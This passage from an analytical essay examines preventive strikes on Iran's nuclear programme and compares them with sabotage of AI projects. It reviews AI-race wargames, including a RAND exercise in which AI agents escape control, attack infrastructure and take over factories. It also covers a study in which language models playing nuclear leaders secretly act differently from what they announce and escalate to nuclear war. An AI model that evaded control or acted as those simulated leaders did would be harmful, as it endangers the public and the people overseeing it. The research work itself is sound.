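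Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. By then Iran's allied militias and air defences were much weaker, and President Trump, unlike President Biden, was willing to approve an attack. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, apart from one whose location is still uncertain, and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists.

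Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran differ. QOSHE's *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions* reports an early American military intelligence assessment that the delay was less than six months. Brewer thinks the strikes removed Iran's option of building a bomb in the near term. If the early estimate was right, an attacker relying on air strikes alone would have to strike about twice a year. At that rate, if each strike on a nuclear-armed developer carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the total risk over two years would be about 19%.

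The strikes did not destroy the uranium that Iran had enriched. Gerami (2026), in *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear*, cites an IAEA report of 27 February 2026 that gave the last verified stock as 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten weapons after further enrichment. CFR's *Better Than Nothing Deals* puts the number of weapons at roughly twelve. Iran had stored the material in tunnels at Isfahan that the June strikes left structurally intact. By January 2026, satellite images showed repair work at the complex there.

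The IAEA's loss of access may be the clearest effect of the attack. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

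That month Iran told the agency that inspection talks could not progress while it was under threat of attack, according to Enikos, a Greek news site. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give developers a reason to accept inspections. Iran gives the threat as its reason for refusing them, although a government with something to hide might give the same reason.

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Nuclear talks in Geneva had just ended without a deal. They also bombed Iran's missile forces and leadership, and Gerami calls the campaign a regime change operation. The attacks killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had halted the weapons programme in 2003 and, according to American and Israeli intelligence before the 2025 strikes, had not authorised a bomb. His successor may be more willing to authorise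 one.

Iran's responses to the two campaigns show how much a government's restraint depends on what it thinks the attacker wants. In June 2025 Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, which made it easier for both sides to stop. In 2026 it gave no warning and hit American bases in four Gulf states within hours. Its forces seem not to have waited for central orders, and Gerami infers that commanders already had permission to respond. Schelling described this kind of loss of control, but the risk of it did not prevent the attack.

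The war also made Iran doubt that concessions would end the danger. In June 2026 the two sides agreed on a memorandum that would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire. In November he asked what use an agreement was if war began again two months later. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that the Americans wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock and never resume enrichment, while Iran refused to send the material abroad.

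Arab News' *Trump says he wants 'real deal' with Iran* reports that by then Iran was attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz and had struck an air base in Kuwait, and Trump had put off his next decision about the war until the new year. The attack on the nuclear programme was meant to remove one danger but had left the attackers facing several others, though these were partly a result of the second campaign, which had much larger aims.

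Some analysts viewed the first campaign more favourably. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, argues that it ended a dangerous situation in which Iran was accumulating enriched uranium, resuming weapons research and expanding its missile force. He also thinks it could strengthen the case of Iranians who favour hedging over building a bomb. Horschig (2025), in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy*, argues that the strikes did not set back international efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both wrote before the second campaign.

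### Safety after an attack

Kreps and Fuhrmann measured how much attacks delayed nuclear programmes and did not measure accidents, so the effect on safety mostly has to be inferred. The 2025 strikes killed people who understood Iran's programme and left highly enriched uranium in or near damaged sites without outside monitoring. Both make an accident or theft more likely, though neither is known to have caused one. The interest in a cruder bomb suggests that a project may also lower its technical standards out of fear, before any attack.

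Fear of attack can interrupt inspections too. After attacking Israel with missiles and drones in April 2024, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, probably because it expected Israel to retaliate. Brewer notes that this was risky because others could have mistaken it for the start of a rush to build a bomb. An AI developer that sent outside testers away during a crisis could cause similar alarm.

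### Where the comparison with AI fails

Israel and the United States could attack Iran partly because everyone involved expected them to win a conventional war. Brewer thinks this also explains Iran's measured responses in 2024 and 2025. China and the United States have no such advantage over each other, and both have nuclear weapons, so either would probably be more reluctant to attack the other's AI projects.

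A nuclear-armed developer would also lack one of Iraq's motives for trying harder. States that suffer a strike may want a bomb to deter the next one, but the United States and China already have that deterrent. The motive would return if the developer thought AI was about to make its arsenal vulnerable.

AI projects are commercial and spread across many companies. If an attacker destroyed one company's data centre, the other companies would keep working and might hire its staff. Companies also earn money from AI, so they have reasons to rebuild besides security. But a company answers to investors, insurers and customers, who might give up on a dangerous project sooner than Iran's leaders did. An attack might also frighten foreign suppliers of chips and equipment, as Israel's raid frightened France, though this would have less effect on a country that could make its own.

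A short delay could be more useful against an AI project than against a nuclear programme. Israel would gain little if Iran got the bomb six months later than planned. But if China were six months behind an American developer, sabotage that delayed the developer by six months would let China catch up, even if the developer later rebuilt everything. That makes the attack more tempting.

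## Games and exercises about AI rivalry

No leader is publicly known to have had to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, but players in exercises have made that decision repeatedly. They act as governments and companies, and a facilitator tells them the results of their choices. Because players have nothing real to lose, exercises are poor evidence of how often leaders would attack or back down. They are better evidence of which options people think of and why they choose them. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about wargames played only once or twice.

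### Attacks by the side that is behind

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three of the game's designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and the largest, at conferences, had up to 60. The players included people from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

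Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what to research without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then determines the results, partly by rolling dice, and a team with more military or cyber power has a better chance of success. When a team builds transformative AI, another roll decides whether the system is safe.

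Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. In one example, China and Tencent hacked Alphabet to halt its project or steal the technology. Other games ended in military conflict, and players used nuclear weapons in a few. The facilitators rarely give exact numbers, and they filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

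The attackers had the two motives that supporters of MAIM describe. Players who were behind feared that the leader's AI would end their state's independence. Some also attacked because they thought the leading companies were neglecting safety. This motive was more common when China was watching two American companies race each other. These games support the claim that states would try to sabotage each other's projects by default. They provide much less evidence on whether the threat of sabotage works, because the facilitators mostly describe attacks meant to stop a project, not threats meant to persuade a rival to stop it.

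The facilitators think military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, set back safety research and gave teams a strong reason to deploy their AI quickly in the confusion. This fits the earlier example of a developer that hurries because it expects sabotage. But players also hurried without being attacked. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Players may have had little reason to wait because the game was nearly over, whereas a real government would have to live with the consequences.

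### Deals, theft and promises of independence

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI together in only a few games. In those games, facilitators sometimes asked each team in secret whether it would keep its word, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The question may have encouraged cheating. Deals made in a hurry at the end usually failed too. Games tended to go better when players built trust early, agreed on ways to verify compliance, and paused before anyone had human-level AI.

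The facilitators came to attach special importance to promises that whoever built transformative AI first would leave other states their independence. Such a promise could make an attack less likely by reducing what the trailing side expects to lose. In the worked example, cutting that loss from 50 to 20 lowers the risk of war the threatener will accept from 50% to 20%. But the winner might be strong enough to break its promise, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues know of no established way to prevent this. They think the two sides would have to build safeguards into the AI systems and inspect each other's work, which would require unprecedented cooperation.

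Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events in the games. In theory, such theft could calm a state that is behind. Late in a game, it sometimes led to negotiations and sometimes to rapid escalation, and sometimes nobody responded and both sides deployed their AI. Stealing a model therefore seems an unreliable way to calm a race that is nearly over, although it might work better earlier.

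The facilitators also noticed that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a military build-up, perhaps because players could keep it secret. Like players in the earlier cyber wargame, these players saw cyberattacks as milder than military action because they thought such attacks broke fewer norms. If governments think the same way, they may start sabotaging a project without expecting much danger, and so create a risk of war without using it to put pressure on the developer.

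TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow Chinese AI development. The moderator told the 12 players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The Americans had raised the risk of war, but apparently as a side effect of trying to deny China chips.

This example also shows how much depends on the facilitator, who decided that the export ban had raised the risk. Another facilitator might have judged it less dangerous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the people who designed the game also ran and wrote about it, so they may have steered its stories. They also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, though they later thought the game had been closer to the truth than their forecasts.

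The games are also weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave. Only one of the 43 took place in Asia, in Singapore, and eight were entirely online. Most players were from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing a Western government or company. The Chinese team's attacks usually reflected what Westerners thought China would do.

### An attack that nobody could explain

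Robot Insurgency is a RAND exercise, begun in spring 2025, about a crisis in which the players do not know who attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs. Each run had a different group of 11 to 14 players, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, and had two hours to agree on advice for the president.

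In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories.

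The response that players favoured in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

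Players saw these options as incompatible, since the United States could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. A wrong guess about who was responsible could therefore start a confrontation with the country whose help the United States most needed. The danger is realistic, because OpenAI took about as long as the gap between the two turns to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

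Players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards harsher responses and towards preventing the next attack, even if that caused disruption. This suggests that if a threatener uses an unpredictable danger to make a developer give way, the developer's government might strike back instead. But the exercise did not test brinkmanship directly, because nobody had made a demand that the players could meet to end the danger.

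Players in all four runs wanted to attack the AI agents after learning that they were responsible. They discussed options ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The agents had spread worldwide, so some of the infected data centres might have been in China. If the United States attacked those without China's agreement, the Chinese government might think it was the real target.

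All four groups also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any such crisis, to discuss AI agents that had escaped control. The United States and China have since announced a channel for AI incidents. The groups' agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if only half of all such groups would ask for a channel, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that all four did. Nobody played China, so no group found out whether China would answer or believe what it heard.

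Smith and colleagues focus on the questions players asked and the tools they wanted, and do not count how many groups recommended each response. The exercise can therefore show what officials might argue about in such a crisis, but not how likely they would be to choose war or restraint.

### Language models as crisis leaders

Researchers can run more games if language models replace human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, covering seven kinds of crisis. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

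Payne also added accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only that model about the accident. Each side therefore faced a danger that neither fully controlled, as Schelling's argument requires.

Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had a "'madman' window", because its rival might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. This fits the madman theory rather than Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, because it relied on the rival mistaking an accident for a choice, as Kennedy's advisers did when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba.

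The models' written reasoning shows that they could recognise uncontrolled escalation, but recognising it did not reliably make them stop. In a game against Gemini, Claude described how each side might mistake the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. In a game against a copy of itself, it wrote that the two sides were in an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign. It reasoned that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

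Threats rarely succeeded. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be as mild as a signal, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The figure fell to 18% when the first side used tactical nuclear weapons or went further. No model ever chose any of the simulation's eight kinds of concession. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

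GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It typically went no further than nuclear posturing without one, but with one it typically went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight that had one. A government that expected a rival to finish a superintelligence by a certain date might feel similar pressure. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot be sure that the deadline alone caused the change.

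All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that an accident turned into all-out war. These two cases illustrate the danger of accidental escalation in brinkmanship, but they don't show how likely it is, because Payne set the chance of an accident himself.

A language model's play is weak evidence of what a leader would do. A model has no cities or family to lose, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Every game also produced a winner, even when it ended in all-out nuclear war, whereas Schelling's argument assumes that both sides would lose such a war. Payne notes that the models' training probably included a lot of Cold War strategic writing. A model that reasons like Schelling may be repeating him, so its reasoning does not show that he was right.

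The results also depend heavily on the model. In the same crisis over an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of a strategic nuclear strike within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A government could not tell which of these games, if either, resembled a confrontation between Washington and Beijing.

Comparisons of AI and human players have produced mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. But in NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a wargame about Taiwan at George Mason University, the AI-led American team was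 the more cautious one.

The human-led team in that game came closest to using Schelling's idea successfully. It decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands near the Chinese coast, but it sent warships to escort vessels through China's blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. Escorting ships creates a risk of a clash that neither government has chosen. China backed down against this team but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI-led one. The human team's pressure may have made the difference, but each team played the crisis only once, and the players representing China could back down without giving up anything real.

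Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. This supports Schelling's claim that a threatener can gain from not fully controlling what happens next, but it does not show that the other side would give way.
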